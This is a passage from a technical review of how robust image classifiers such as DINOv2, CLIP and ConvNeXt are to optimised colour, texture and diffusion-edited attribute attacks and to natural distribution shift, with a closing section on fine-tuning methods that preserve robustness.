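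Most of DINOv2's lead comes from the Kaleidoscope attack. Without it, DINOv2's mean is 29.1%, compared with 26.8% for the ViT-B trained on attacked images and 26.3% for ConvNeXt-V2-L. On each of the other three attacks, at least one other model in the table does better than DINOv2.

Kaleidoscope also depends less on the search than the other attacks do, at least for some networks. In a separate test on 1,000 images, polygons with random colours reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 6.3%. DINOv2's high score may therefore reflect an ability to recognise partly covered objects more than resistance to adversarial colours. This would fit the results of Zimmerli and colleagues, where DINOv2-G withstood its worst mask far better than CLIP models withstood theirs.

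Randomness in the search explains little of the difference between models. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the benchmark from five random starts, the standard deviation of UA2 was at most 0.1 points, but they did this only for two ResNet-50 networks, not for DINOv2.

People can still recognise most of the altered pictures. Four raters labelled each image in a multiple-choice test on 200 ImageNet classes, and the majority answer counted. Accuracy was 95.4% on unaltered pictures and averaged 89.5% over the four colour and texture attacks. It was lowest under Glitch, at 80.2%, and raters judged 16% of the Glitch images too corrupted or ambiguous to label, so image quality explains some of the models' errors under that attack. The models also had a harder task because they chose among 1,000 classes, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points between people and DINOv2.

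### More images or a better recipe

Much of the progress since ResNet-50 required no additional images. ConvNeXt-V2-H was trained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet images as ResNet-50, but it averages 22.9% across the four attacks, compared with 1.9% for ResNet-50. This gain is two thirds of the gap between ResNet-50 and DINOv2.

Self-supervised pretraining may be part of the reason. Kaufmann and colleagues compared ConvNeXt-V2 with the original ConvNeXt at three model sizes. ConvNeXt-V2 adds a new normalisation layer and a self-supervised pretraining stage in which the network fills in hidden parts of images.

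| Parameters | UA2, ConvNeXt-V1 | UA2, ConvNeXt-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| 89 million | 9.7 | 14.9 |
| 198 million | 10.6 | 19.1 |

The gain is between 4.7 and 8.5 points, though the comparison does not separate the pretraining from the new layer.

Two ConvNeXt-V2 models allow a rough test of additional data, and no other comparison in the benchmark's tables comes as close to changing the amount of data alone. The largest ConvNeXt-V2 in this comparison has the same number of parameters as the ConvNeXt-V2-L trained with ImageNet-22K, and its lower accuracy on unaltered images (85.8% against 87.3%) suggests that it was trained on ImageNet-1K alone. If so, training on about twelve times as many images raised accuracy on unaltered images by 1.5 points but UA2 by only 0.1, from 19.1% to 19.2%. This is only one pair of models, and ImageNet-22K is a labelled dataset smaller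 than web-scale collections.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues report that larger ConvNeXt-V2 models generally resist the attacks better, with diminishing returns. However, the H model has a lower UA2, at 17.7%, than the smaller L model. The paper's text gives the H model 19.1%, but the model's eight scores average 17.7%.

DINOv2 differs from the ConvNeXt models in architecture, training objective and data, and possibly in its classification head. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it was produced by large-scale self-supervised pretraining, but their comparison cannot isolate the effect of scale. The models that Oquab and colleagues trained on three different datasets would be a better test, because they share an architecture and training method.

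Kaufmann and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-L/14 but give its score only in a chart and do not discuss it. They call DINOv2 the best performer on the benchmark, so CLIP must have scored lower, even though OpenAI trained it on nearly three times as many images. They do not specify whether CLIP used prompts or a trained head.

Some simpler changes to training also helped ResNet-50. CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, raised UA2 from 1.6% to 6.1%. Training on L-infinity attacks raised it to 10.0%, and training on L2 attacks, which limit the total size of the pixel changes, raised it to 13.9%. A network can therefore gain resistance to these patterns without training on them or on additional photographs.

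### Random settings and optimised settings

Testing models with random attack settings can favour the one that is more vulnerable to optimised settings. With random settings for the same eight attacks, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 55.2% accurate and the one trained on L2 attacks was 43.2% accurate. With optimised settings, accuracy fell to 1.6% for the ordinary network and 13.9% for the L2-trained one.

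In another experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues compared their gradient-based method with a randomised grid search that used 1,000 trials per image. UA2 was 7.2% under the gradient search and 74.1% under the random search. These attacks have so many adjustable values that even 1,000 guesses rarely find a combination that fools the model. The low success rates of random colour changes and fixed masks therefore give no useful upper limit on how often an optimised pattern would succeed.

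An optimised pattern need not be more conspicuous than a random one. In the 2019 version of their paper, Kang and colleagues found that optimising their snow attack made the flakes fainter, and that these faint flakes caused more errors than heavy random snowfall.

### Was the search strong enough?

DINOv2 ViT-L has 15.3% accuracy under an L-infinity attack limited to 4/255 in the paper's main results, but the paper's shorter table gives 27.7% for this attack and 27.2% for UA2. The main results are almost certainly correct, because an appendix repeats the 15.3% and the eight core scores average 27.7%. The UA2 score may have ended up in the wrong column of the shorter table.

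Even 15.3% is suspiciously high, because the other networks in the main results that had no training on attacked images all score between 0.0% and 0.5%. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore tested DINOv2 again with AutoAttack, a set of stronger attack methods. One of these, APGD, changes its step size during the search, and a targeted version also aims at specific wrong classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

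| Attack | Limit | ResNet-50, trained on attacks | DINOv2 ViT-B | DINOv2 ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 46.8 | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| PGD | 4/255 | 38.9 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 23.9 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| APGD | 4/255 | 37.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| APGD with targeted version | 4/255 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The PGD results alone should have raised doubts. When the limit increases from 2/255 to 8/255, the attack-trained ResNet-50 loses half its accuracy, but DINOv2 ViT-L loses only 2.3 points. Quadrupling the limit should make the attack much more effective against a network this fragile, so the small drop suggests that PGD's search gets stuck on some images. Both versions of APGD reduce DINOv2's accuracy to zero even at 2/255.

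Better step sizes alone do not always make an attack strong enough to break a model. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, DINOv2 ViT-L had 39.7% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 17.3% under APGD. Its accuracy fell to zero only when targeted attacks were added.

Other tests found no resistance to pixel attacks in related models. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) ran 100 steps of APGD at 4/255 on a task in which a model chooses which of two pictures looks more like a third, so random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 1.1% for the first DINO and from 81.7% to 0.0% for CLIP ViT-L/14. *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports that CLIP has no robustness even at 2/255. The DINO objective itself does not seem to help, since transformers pretrained with DINO were about as vulnerable as supervised ones in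 *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022).

The UA2 scores come from the same kind of PGD search, with fixed step sizes, so they may overstate DINOv2's resistance too. The search seems to fail in a similar way on the JPEG attack, which makes small changes to an image's compressed form. DINOv2 has 14.3% accuracy under this attack, close to its 15.3% under the L-infinity attack, while the other networks without attack training have at most 0.2%. If a stronger search reduced the JPEG score to zero, DINOv2's UA2 would fall from 27.7% to 25.9%, practically the same as the attack-trained ViT-B's score.

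The effect on the colour and texture scores is harder to estimate. If, pessimistically, 15.3 points of DINOv2's score on each of the four attacks came from images where the search got stuck, its four-attack mean would fall from 33.4% to 18.1%, below both ConvNeXt-V2 models. This correction is probably too large, because a search over polygon colours may get stuck less often than a search over pixels. The other models' scores could also be too high. Still, DINOv2's lead on colour and texture attacks is uncertain until someone repeats them with a stronger search.

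### Attacks that recolour or retexture the object

Several older attacks come closer to the green or snakeskin-covered fox. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) introduced cAdv, which uses a network that colours greyscale photographs and accepts hints about which colours belong where. The attack adjusts the hints, and the mask that marks their positions, until the recoloured picture fools the classifier. It can also adjust the network's weights, which makes the search easier but produces unrealistic colours.

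A companion attack, tAdv, changes texture using a method based on style transfer. It shifts the fine patterns in a picture towards those of another image while pushing the classifier towards a wrong answer. Unlike the cue-conflict test, which also mixes shape and texture but uses fixed images, tAdv fits the texture to the model under attack.

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) works without gradients. It divides a picture into regions and tries random new colours until the model makes a mistake. Regions such as skin and sky have to stay within ranges that people perceive as natural, while other objects can change more freely. Natural Color Fool (2022) instead takes its colours from real photographs of similar things.

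As of October 2026, published tests of these four attacks on CLIP, SigLIP or DINO models are hard to find and may not exist. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested ColorFool on three networks in 2019, before any of these encoders existed.

The evidence for CLIP is indirect. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) describes CLIP's embeddings as relatively stable under colour jitter, but jitter is random, not optimised. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) optimises its attack, but over pixels rather than colours. Restricted to low-frequency changes, which vary smoothly across the picture, the attack needed a limit of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255. CLIP is thus much less sensitive to smooth changes than to high-frequency changes of the same size, but a colour attack can make much larger changes without hiding the object. Neither result tests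 the idea that web-scale data protects CLIP by covering most colour changes.

The defence blurs the picture and compares the embeddings of the blurred and original versions. If their cosine similarity is below 0.85, it treats the picture as attacked and adjusts the pixels to move its embedding towards that of the blurred version. Against AutoAttack at 4/255, it raises CLIP's average accuracy on six general object datasets from 0.0% to 66.4%.

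### Direct and transferred attacks

Testing a model on images optimised against a different model takes less compute than optimising new ones. Kaufmann and colleagues tried this with 1,000 images and several networks. The table gives the mean percentage accuracy over the four colour and texture attacks. The transferred images were optimised against ResNet-50, except in the ResNet-50 row, where they were optimised against ViT-S.

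| Tested model | Random settings | Transferred attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.4 | 32.7 | 18.9 |
| ViT-S | 62.4 | 56.0 | 10.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | 69.4 | 64.1 | 16.9 |

Transferred attacks lower ViT-S's accuracy by 6 points more than random settings do, but direct attacks lower it by 52 points more. Testing ViT-S only with images made to attack ResNet-50 would therefore make it look fairly resistant. The direct attacks in this experiment also seem weaker than those in the main results, because they leave ResNet-50 with a UA2 of 13.2% rather than 1.6%.

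The wood overlay shows almost no sign of transfer from ResNet-50 to ViT-S. Accuracy is 69.9% with the transferred pattern and 70.2% with a random one. Recoloured pictures may transfer better than these overlays, since Shamsabadi and colleagues report that ColorFool transferred to unseen classifiers more successfully than five other attacks. A high success rate on CLIP with such pictures would be good evidence that it is vulnerable, but a low rate would be weak evidence that it is resistant, because a direct attack might still succeed.

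### A direct test of scale

Testing whether scale helps requires models that differ in little except their pretraining data. The two MetaCLIP models are good candidates. A model of the same size trained only on ImageNet would serve as a baseline, and all three should use the same kind of classification head. The test should report both robust accuracy and ASR.

For simple colour changes, researchers could test all 8,000 combinations of 20 hues, 20 saturations and 20 brightness levels instead of using gradients. Nie and colleagues measured 3.37 milliseconds per image for undefended CLIP on a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, testing every combination on 1,000 images would take about seven and a half hours per model. An exhaustive search can't get stuck in a local optimum, and it would also show what share of the settings fools the model on each image.

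Attacks that recolour each region separately or change textures have so many settings that they need a gradient search with adaptive step sizes, several random starts and specific wrong classes as targets. If raising the attack budget hardly changes a model's accuracy, as happened with DINOv2 under PGD, the search is probably failing.

Human raters should label the pictures that fooled the models rather than a random sample of altered pictures. The optimiser may produce the colours of a grey fox, in which case a person might label the picture as the model did.

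## Edited attributes and generated counterfactual images

Moving a fox from a meadow to a car park in a photo requires generating a new background, whereas a hue rotation only requires choosing one number. Since 2023, researchers have made such changes with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Their test sets cover backgrounds, sizes, materials and textures. CLIP does worse than ImageNet-trained models on some of these sets and better on others, partly because of how researchers made and selected the images.

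### Redrawing the background around an object

Training a diffusion model starts with adding noise to photographs. If $x_0$ is the original, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, the noisy version is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

A network learns to predict the noise in $x_t$. Subtracting the prediction gives an estimate $\hat x_0$ of the clean image. Many small denoising steps in sequence can turn pure noise into a new image.

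Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, used this process to edit ImageNet photographs of animals. They add only a moderate amount of noise, which preserves the general layout, and then denoise the picture. At every step they put back the original animal at the matching noise level, using a mask $M$ that equals 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere:

$$x_{t-1}=M\odot x^{\text{animal}}_{t-1}+(1-M)\odot x^{\text{background}}_{t-1}$$

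The model keeps the animal's original pixels and blends the new background into them. Li and colleagues steer the background by computing a score from $\hat x_0$ and shifting each step along the score's gradient. One score adds up the amplitudes of the image's spatial frequencies, so raising it makes the background busier. To change the animal's size, position or direction, they erase it, fill the gap and blend a transformed copy into the scene.

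The dataset contains 11 versions of each of 4,352 photographs from 373 classes. One version is a control, noised and denoised without steering. Four have a new background (simpler, busier, borrowed from another photograph, or adversarial), four make the animal larger or smaller, one moves it to a random position, and one rotates it by a random angle.

For the adversarial background, the score is a classifier's error on the true label. This classifier comes with OpenAI's diffusion software and is not one of the models under test, so the attack is transferred, and a small drop in accuracy is only weak evidence of resistance. No classifier influenced the other edits, so their results show average-case performance.

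### CLIP's losses on ImageNet-E

The table gives each model's accuracy on the unedited photographs in per cent, then the percentage points it loses. The average covers all edits except the control. In the small-object edit, the animal fills 5% of the picture.

| Model | Unedited | Control | Busier background | Adversarial background | Small object | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.69 | 1.97 | 13.35 | 29.92 | 21.26 | 15.72 |
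| CLIP ResNet-50, zero-shot | 72.38 | 6.03 | 16.72 | 35.07 | 26.48 | 20.77 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.38 | 0.83 | 8.43 | 26.60 | 14.51 | 11.05 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 80.01 | 4.88 | 15.28 | 36.14 | 25.31 | 19.06 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 93.68 | 2.17 | 11.83 | 38.33 | 23.32 | 18.30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, zero-shot | 88.01 | 3.16 | 12.25 | 29.69 | 19.94 | 15.02 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, fine-tuned | 96.97 | 1.29 | 6.18 | 19.93 | 10.98 | 8.47 |

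Zero-shot CLIP loses more than the ordinary model in both pairs that share an architecture. For ViT-B/16, an appendix gives average losses of 19.21 points instead of 19.06 for CLIP, and 17.86 instead of 18.30 for the fine-tuned model. The 19.21 is probably a mistake, because the appendix repeats the control value in the column for enlarged animals for this model and the two larger CLIP models in the table. Neither discrepancy affects the comparison.

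Li and colleagues do not specify the training data of the ordinary ViT-B/16. They took its weights from timm, a public model library whose standard ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, so this model probably learned from about 14 million images. The ResNet-50 pair is therefore the better comparison between web-scale data and ImageNet-1K alone, although the two ResNets also differ in other ways, including the classification head.

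Generator artefacts account for part of CLIP's extra drop in accuracy. Noising and denoising the background without steering lowers accuracy by 0.83 points for the ordinary ViT-B/16 and 4.88 for CLIP. Li and colleagues call this effect negligible, which is fair for most of their models but not for CLIP. Subtracting these control drops reduces CLIP's disadvantage from 6.9 to 2.8 points on the busier background, and from 9.5 to 5.5 on the adversarial one. Sensitivity to such artefacts is also a weakness, but a different one from relying on the background.

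### Starting from 80% or from 95%

Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 starts with 80.01% accuracy and the ordinary ViT-B/16 with 95.38%, so the gap between their losses is even wider when measured as a share of starting accuracy. On average, CLIP loses 24% of its starting accuracy and the ordinary model loses 12%. On the adversarial background, CLIP loses 45% and the ordinary model loses 28%.

Effective robustness supports the opposite conclusion, that CLIP is more robust than the ordinary models. A line fitted on the logit scale to the 14 ordinary models in the main results predicts about 53% accuracy on edited images for a model with 80% accuracy on the originals, but CLIP reaches 61%. The prediction is shaky because all 14 models score between 92% and 96% on the originals. A ResNet-50 trained on attacked images, which scores 82% on the originals, also lies about 7 points above the line, so the line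 may be too low in that range.

Fine-tuning brings CLIP's starting accuracy into the range of the other models, so no extrapolation is needed. Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and reached 93.68% on the unedited photographs. The line predicts about 80% on the edited ones, but the model gets only 75 to 76%. ResNet-101 starts at 94.00% and loses 15.21 points, three fewer than the fine-tuned CLIP model. The fine-tuned ViT-L/14 is close to the line. Web-scale pretraining therefore gave neither fine-tuned model an advantage over ordinary models of similar accuracy, although a different fine-tuning method might have produced one.

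Fine-tuning made CLIP more accurate on the edited pictures. For ViT-B/16, average accuracy across all the versions rose from 62.1% to 77.2%. The drop in accuracy caused by the adversarial background grew from 36.14 to 38.33 points, but accuracy on those pictures still rose from 44% to 55% because the fine-tuned model was much more accurate on the unedited ones. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, however, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 65.0%. ImageNet-E is evidently much closer to ordinary ImageNet photographs than to renditions, as its makers intended, so CLIP has little opportunity there to benefit from its training on other styles.

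Another comparison in the appendix tests the effect of additional web data more directly. In Noisy Student training, one network labels 300 million extra images and another learns from them. This reduced EfficientNet-B7's average loss from 10.16 to 8.06 points and its adversarial-background loss from 23.36 to 19.96. It made almost no difference for the much smaller EfficientNet-B0, whose average losses were 16.12 and 16.07 points. The method also adds noise and stronger augmentation during training, so the extra images may not account for all of the improvement.

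Changing the training objective can improve robustness about as much as adding images. A ViT-B that trained only on ImageNet and learned to fill in hidden patches before fine-tuning lost 9.05 points on average, two fewer than the ordinary ViT-B/16.

### Images kept because models failed

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses generated pictures instead of edited photographs. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, produced them from prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field" or "A knitted backpack". The prompts combine 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials.

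CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy on these pictures was 95.8% for new backgrounds, 94.0% for textures and 93.8% for materials, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet photographs. The full pool of images therefore shows no average-case weakness in CLIP. This may be partly because the generator has much in common with CLIP. This version of Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a text encoder from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and was trained on LAION images.

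To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that all four of their surrogate models misclassified. Three were CLIP models (ViT-L/14, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels and ResNet-50), and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50. After human checks, 4,835 pictures remained, at most 4% of the pool. The table gives the percentage accuracy of models that were not surrogates.

| Model | ImageNet | New background | New texture | New material |
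|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 13.4 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.5 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 25.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 65.0 | 6.6 | 12.3 | 13.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.1 | 18.7 | 33.3 | 30.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 29.3 |

These low scores reflect the selection as much as the models. Suppose a surrogate misclassifies 50 out of 1,000 generated images, and two other models each misclassify 100. If one of them makes 40 of the surrogate's 50 mistakes and the other makes only 10, they score 20% and 80% on the selected images, although they are equally accurate on the full pool. The selected score is

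$$P(\text{tested model right}\mid\text{all surrogates wrong})$$

which depends on how many mistakes the models share. A different set of surrogates could therefore reverse a ranking.

Zhang and colleagues showed how strong this effect is by applying the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no change of background or texture. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 67.95% on the full set but only 11.09% on the photographs that fooled the surrogates, which is lower than its 21.9% on ImageNet-D. Selection alone can therefore produce a drop as large as the headline result. When they increased the number of surrogates from one to eight, the accuracy of new models kept falling, though more slowly after four.

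Three of the surrogates are CLIP models, so the selection should put other CLIP models at a disadvantage. They still do better than ordinary models of the same architecture on all three kinds of change, which is some evidence that web-scale pretraining helps with unusual textures and materials, at least in generated pictures. The ordinary models' accuracy on the unselected pool would show whether the advantage holds on average, but the published results for that pool cover only CLIP ViT-L/14. ImageNet-D supports the claim that some pictures fool many models at once, but it can't show how common such pictures are or how often an attacker who targets one particular model would succeed.

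Comparing two ConvNeXt models better isolates the effect of more training data. The one pretrained on ImageNet-22K was more accurate on all three parts of ImageNet-D than the one trained only on ImageNet-1K, especially on new backgrounds. However, ImageNet-22K is much smaller than web-scale datasets, and neither model has the same architecture as the three CLIP surrogates.

Zhang and colleagues also tested pictures with replaced textures, on which CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 40.6% and the ordinary ViT-B/16 scored 31.0%. In Wang's benchmark, the ordinary model scored higher. The two studies probably used different images. The classifier scores in *ImageNet-D* are all multiples of 1/1,280, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues used Geirhos's cue-conflict set of 1,280 pictures, whereas Wang and colleagues tested on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

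The benchmark also tests models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA, which passes the output of a CLIP encoder to a language model, scored 49.65%, and MiniGPT-4 scored 71.96%. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the models chose between two answers, the true class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked highest, so random guessing would score 50%.

Tu and colleagues used a fairer format, giving CLIP and six LLaVA models the same four options. They report that LLaVA can do better than CLIP on difficult categories. Some of the six use a SigLIP encoder and others use CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, which was one of the surrogates, so the selection may favour the SigLIP versions.

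### Wrong labels among the hard images

Keeping only the failures also concentrates labelling errors. A generator that receives the prompt "a ladle made of wood" sometimes draws a spoon. A good classifier will answer "spoon", and the benchmark will record a failure. If a share $e$ of the pool has a wrong label and the surrogates jointly fail on a share $f$ of the rest, wrong labels make up

$$\frac{e}{e+f(1-e)}$$

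of the selected images, assuming that the surrogates never guess the wrong label by accident. With $e=1\%$ and $f=4\%$, one selected image in five has a wrong label.

A set like ImageNet-D therefore needs human checks. Graduate students first removed bad pictures, and then 679 crowd workers looked at a sample and answered whether they could recognise the named object and whether the thing in the picture could serve as that object. Ten workers assessed each picture, and hidden test questions were used to catch careless answers. Agreement was 91.09%. Some errors could remain, and the questions were lenient. Someone who would call an object a spoon might agree that it could be a ladle, so the check shows that the label is acceptable without showing that a model's different answer is wrong.

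Unfamiliarity with generated images also lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with about 111,000 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. Its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%, while the same number of additional ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with unusual backgrounds and poses, the generated images raised accuracy by less than 5 points. Much of the gain on ImageNet-D therefore probably came from learning the generator's style or the specific combinations in the prompts.

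### Editing a photograph through its caption

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits photographs without selecting for cases where a model failed. One model writes a caption for the photograph. A language model then changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture (from photograph to painting, for example). Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph to match the new caption. To keep the rest of the picture the same, the method first finds a noise pattern from which the generator reproduces the original. For part of the redrawing, it then reuses the original's attention maps, which link words to regions of the picture.

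They applied this to 15 ImageNet classes in which models tend to rely on context, such as dog sleds and seat belts, and obtained 781 edited images. As a control, they reconstructed the photographs without editing them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original | Reconstructed | Edited | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 74.0 | 5.8 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 79.0 | 6.4 |
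| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 4.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 48.3 | 8.0 |

CLIP loses the most, but with so few images each loss has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so the order could be due to chance. Prabhu and colleagues do not name CLIP's image encoder, and they describe all their models as trained with ImageNet-1K labels, which is not true of the original CLIP. The CLIP row is therefore weak evidence about web-scale pretraining.

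The filters may also put CLIP at a disadvantage. An edited image stays in the set only if its CLIP embedding is closer to the new caption than to the old one, so the set omits edits that leave the embedding nearly unchanged. An edit can move the embedding without changing the label, so this selection is much milder than ImageNet-D's, and LANCE is mainly an average-case test of the edits that a language model tends to generate.

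Label errors could explain a large part of the losses. Fifteen people judged the original label still plausible for 95% of a sample of 50 edited images. If the other 5% have wrong labels, even a perfectly robust model that gets 80% of photographs right would lose up to 4 points, and ResNet-50 lost only 5.8. Wrong labels came from edits such as replacing a typewriter with a stapler in a picture of the class "space bar". The reconstructed photographs do not control for these errors because their content stays the same.

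Colour changes are a type of adjective edit. Adjective edits had the highest label consistency, at 99%, but people who checked the captions found that only 82% of them changed the intended kind of word. Background edits affected the models' confidence most, followed by edits to the type of picture. Individual images suggest that colour can also matter. For example, ResNet-50 became much less confident in the right answer when an edit turned a seat belt buckle from silver to gold, though one image cannot establish a pattern.

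### Searching through a generator

Unlike these test sets, Instruct2Attack (2023) searches for edits that fool the model under test. The user supplies a photograph and an instruction, such as a change of weather. A diffusion model edits the photograph to match, while the attack adjusts the diffusion model's latent code to increase the classifier's error, much as the ImageNet-UA attacks adjust the settings of a pattern.

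Many images fit the instruction "put the fox in a car park", and the attacker searches for one in which the classifier no longer recognises the fox. When the attacker runs this search on the tested model itself, the result supports a claim about the model's worst-case performance, limited by the strength of the search and by the range of images the generator can produce.

The search is difficult because a small change to the code early in the denoising can alter the whole picture. To keep the search moving in a consistent direction, *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) roughly predicts the finished image at each step and uses that prediction as a guide. It starts from only a text instruction, and extends the method to three-dimensional objects.

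As with recolouring, the search may succeed only because the animal is no longer clearly a red fox. The 2025 paper uses the label hierarchy to define errors more carefully, so confusing two closely related classes need not count as a successful attack. This does not help if the generator has drawn something else entirely, because a label far from "red fox" in the hierarchy can then be correct.

### Rendered objects and newer encoders

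Computer graphics avoid several of these problems because the programmer knows which object is in the scene. For the master's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) rendered 3D models of everyday objects in Unreal Engine 5. One dataset varies viewpoint, material, lighting, background and fog. Another replaces each object's surface with plain plastic in nine colours. The vision models tested include DINOv2 and DINOv3.

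Both DINO families were much more accurate than ResNet-50 on the rendered pictures, though all the models had trouble with objects seen from above. The two datasets were about as hard as ObjectNet, and models ranked in a similar order on them and on other datasets with large natural shifts. Leinberger found that supervised fine-tuning often made the encoders depend more on the background. These are average-case results from existing models that differ in size and training method as well as data. The base-size DINOv3 also broke the expected pattern on the plastic objects, so larger models were not always better.

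The plastic objects come closest to the green fox, but turning an object into green plastic replaces its original surface pattern as well as its colour. Either change could cause a drop in accuracy between the normal object and the green plastic one. Comparing green plastic with red plastic isolates the effect of colour, and the thesis reports the difference between the easiest and hardest colours for each model.

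That difference understates what an attacker could do, because the hardest colour varies from object to object. The dataset shows each object in all nine colours, so it could serve as a small worst-case test without new images if an object counted as safe only when the model recognised every version.

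## Fine-tuning that keeps robustness to natural shift

People who need more accuracy than prompts provide usually fine-tune CLIP on labelled photographs, but this can undo some of the robustness gained from web-scale pretraining. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started with OpenAI's best CLIP model, which scored 76.6% on ImageNet with prompts and averaged 73.4% on five naturally shifted test sets. Fine-tuning every weight on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy to 86.2% but lowered the average on the shifted sets to 68.6%. Accuracy rose from 70.5% to 76.8% on ImageNetV2, which closely copies ImageNet, but fell from 89.0% to 79.8% on the renditions in ImageNet-R.

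Several fine-tuning methods avoid most of this loss. Their designers tested them on natural shifts, and those tests don't measure how the methods affect resistance to colour, texture and attribute attacks.

### Why training on ImageNet can hurt elsewhere

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a model with two linear layers. An encoder $B$ turns the input $x$ into features, and a head $v$ turns the features into a prediction, $v^\top Bx$. Training changes $B$ only in the directions that the training inputs cover, but it also changes $v$, which is applied to inputs in every direction.

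A small example shows how training the encoder along with the head can do damage. Suppose the correct output is $2x_1+2x_2$, and the pretrained encoder computes $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$. The head multiplies this by $v$, so $v=2$ is right for every input. Suppose also that $x_2=0$ in all the training data. Training only the head, starting from zero, gives $v=2$. Training both layers also changes $b_1$. With very small steps, $v^2-b_1^2$ stays constant, so training stops at $v\approx1.25$ and $b_1\approx1.60$, where their product is 2. But $b_2$ is still 1, so the model computes $2x_1+1.25x_2$. It fits the training data perfectly but gets the contribution of $x_2$ wrong by more than a third.

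LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) trains the head first, then the whole model. In the example, the head reaches 2 in the first stage, which leaves no error, so the second stage changes nothing. On real data, Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten shifted test sets. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on familiar data and 59.3% on shifted data. Training only the head gave 82.9% and 66.2%, and LP-FT gave 85.7% and 68.9%.

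Their measurements only partly support the theory. In one experiment on animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The familiar images' features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small compared with the theory, in which some directions don't move at all. LP-FT moved both sets of features less than a tenth as much.

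A badly initialised head isn't the whole explanation either. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, started ordinary fine-tuning from CLIP's text embeddings instead of a random head, and accuracy on shifted data still fell by four points. But that head was only 68.3% accurate on ImageNet, which left many errors for fine-tuning to correct by changing the encoder.

### Interpolation, contrastive fine-tuning and soups

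WiSE-FT, the method that Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2021, fine-tunes CLIP in the ordinary way and then mixes the old and new weights:

$$w=(1-a)\,w_{\text{pretrained}}+a\,w_{\text{finetuned}}$$

With $a=0.5$, their model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, beating both of the models it combines on each measure. Mixing the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a useless network. Mixing apparently works here because fine-tuning stays close enough to the starting point that error remains low along the line between the two sets of weights.

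When only the head has changed, mixing weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class, so when the models disagree, the combined prediction tends to match that of the more confident model. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet.

FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") keeps CLIP's contrastive loss. It turns each label into a text prompt, pairs it with the image, and continues training both encoders on these pairs. The loss treats the caption of every other image in the batch as wrong, even if that image shows the same class. In a batch of 512 ImageNet photographs, about 40% share a class with at least one other. Yet when Goyal and colleagues removed these false mismatches on a two-class medical dataset, accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Replacing the contrastive loss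 with the usual classification loss also made results worse, as did freezing the text encoder. Goyal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning should match pretraining exactly, but they can't explain why.

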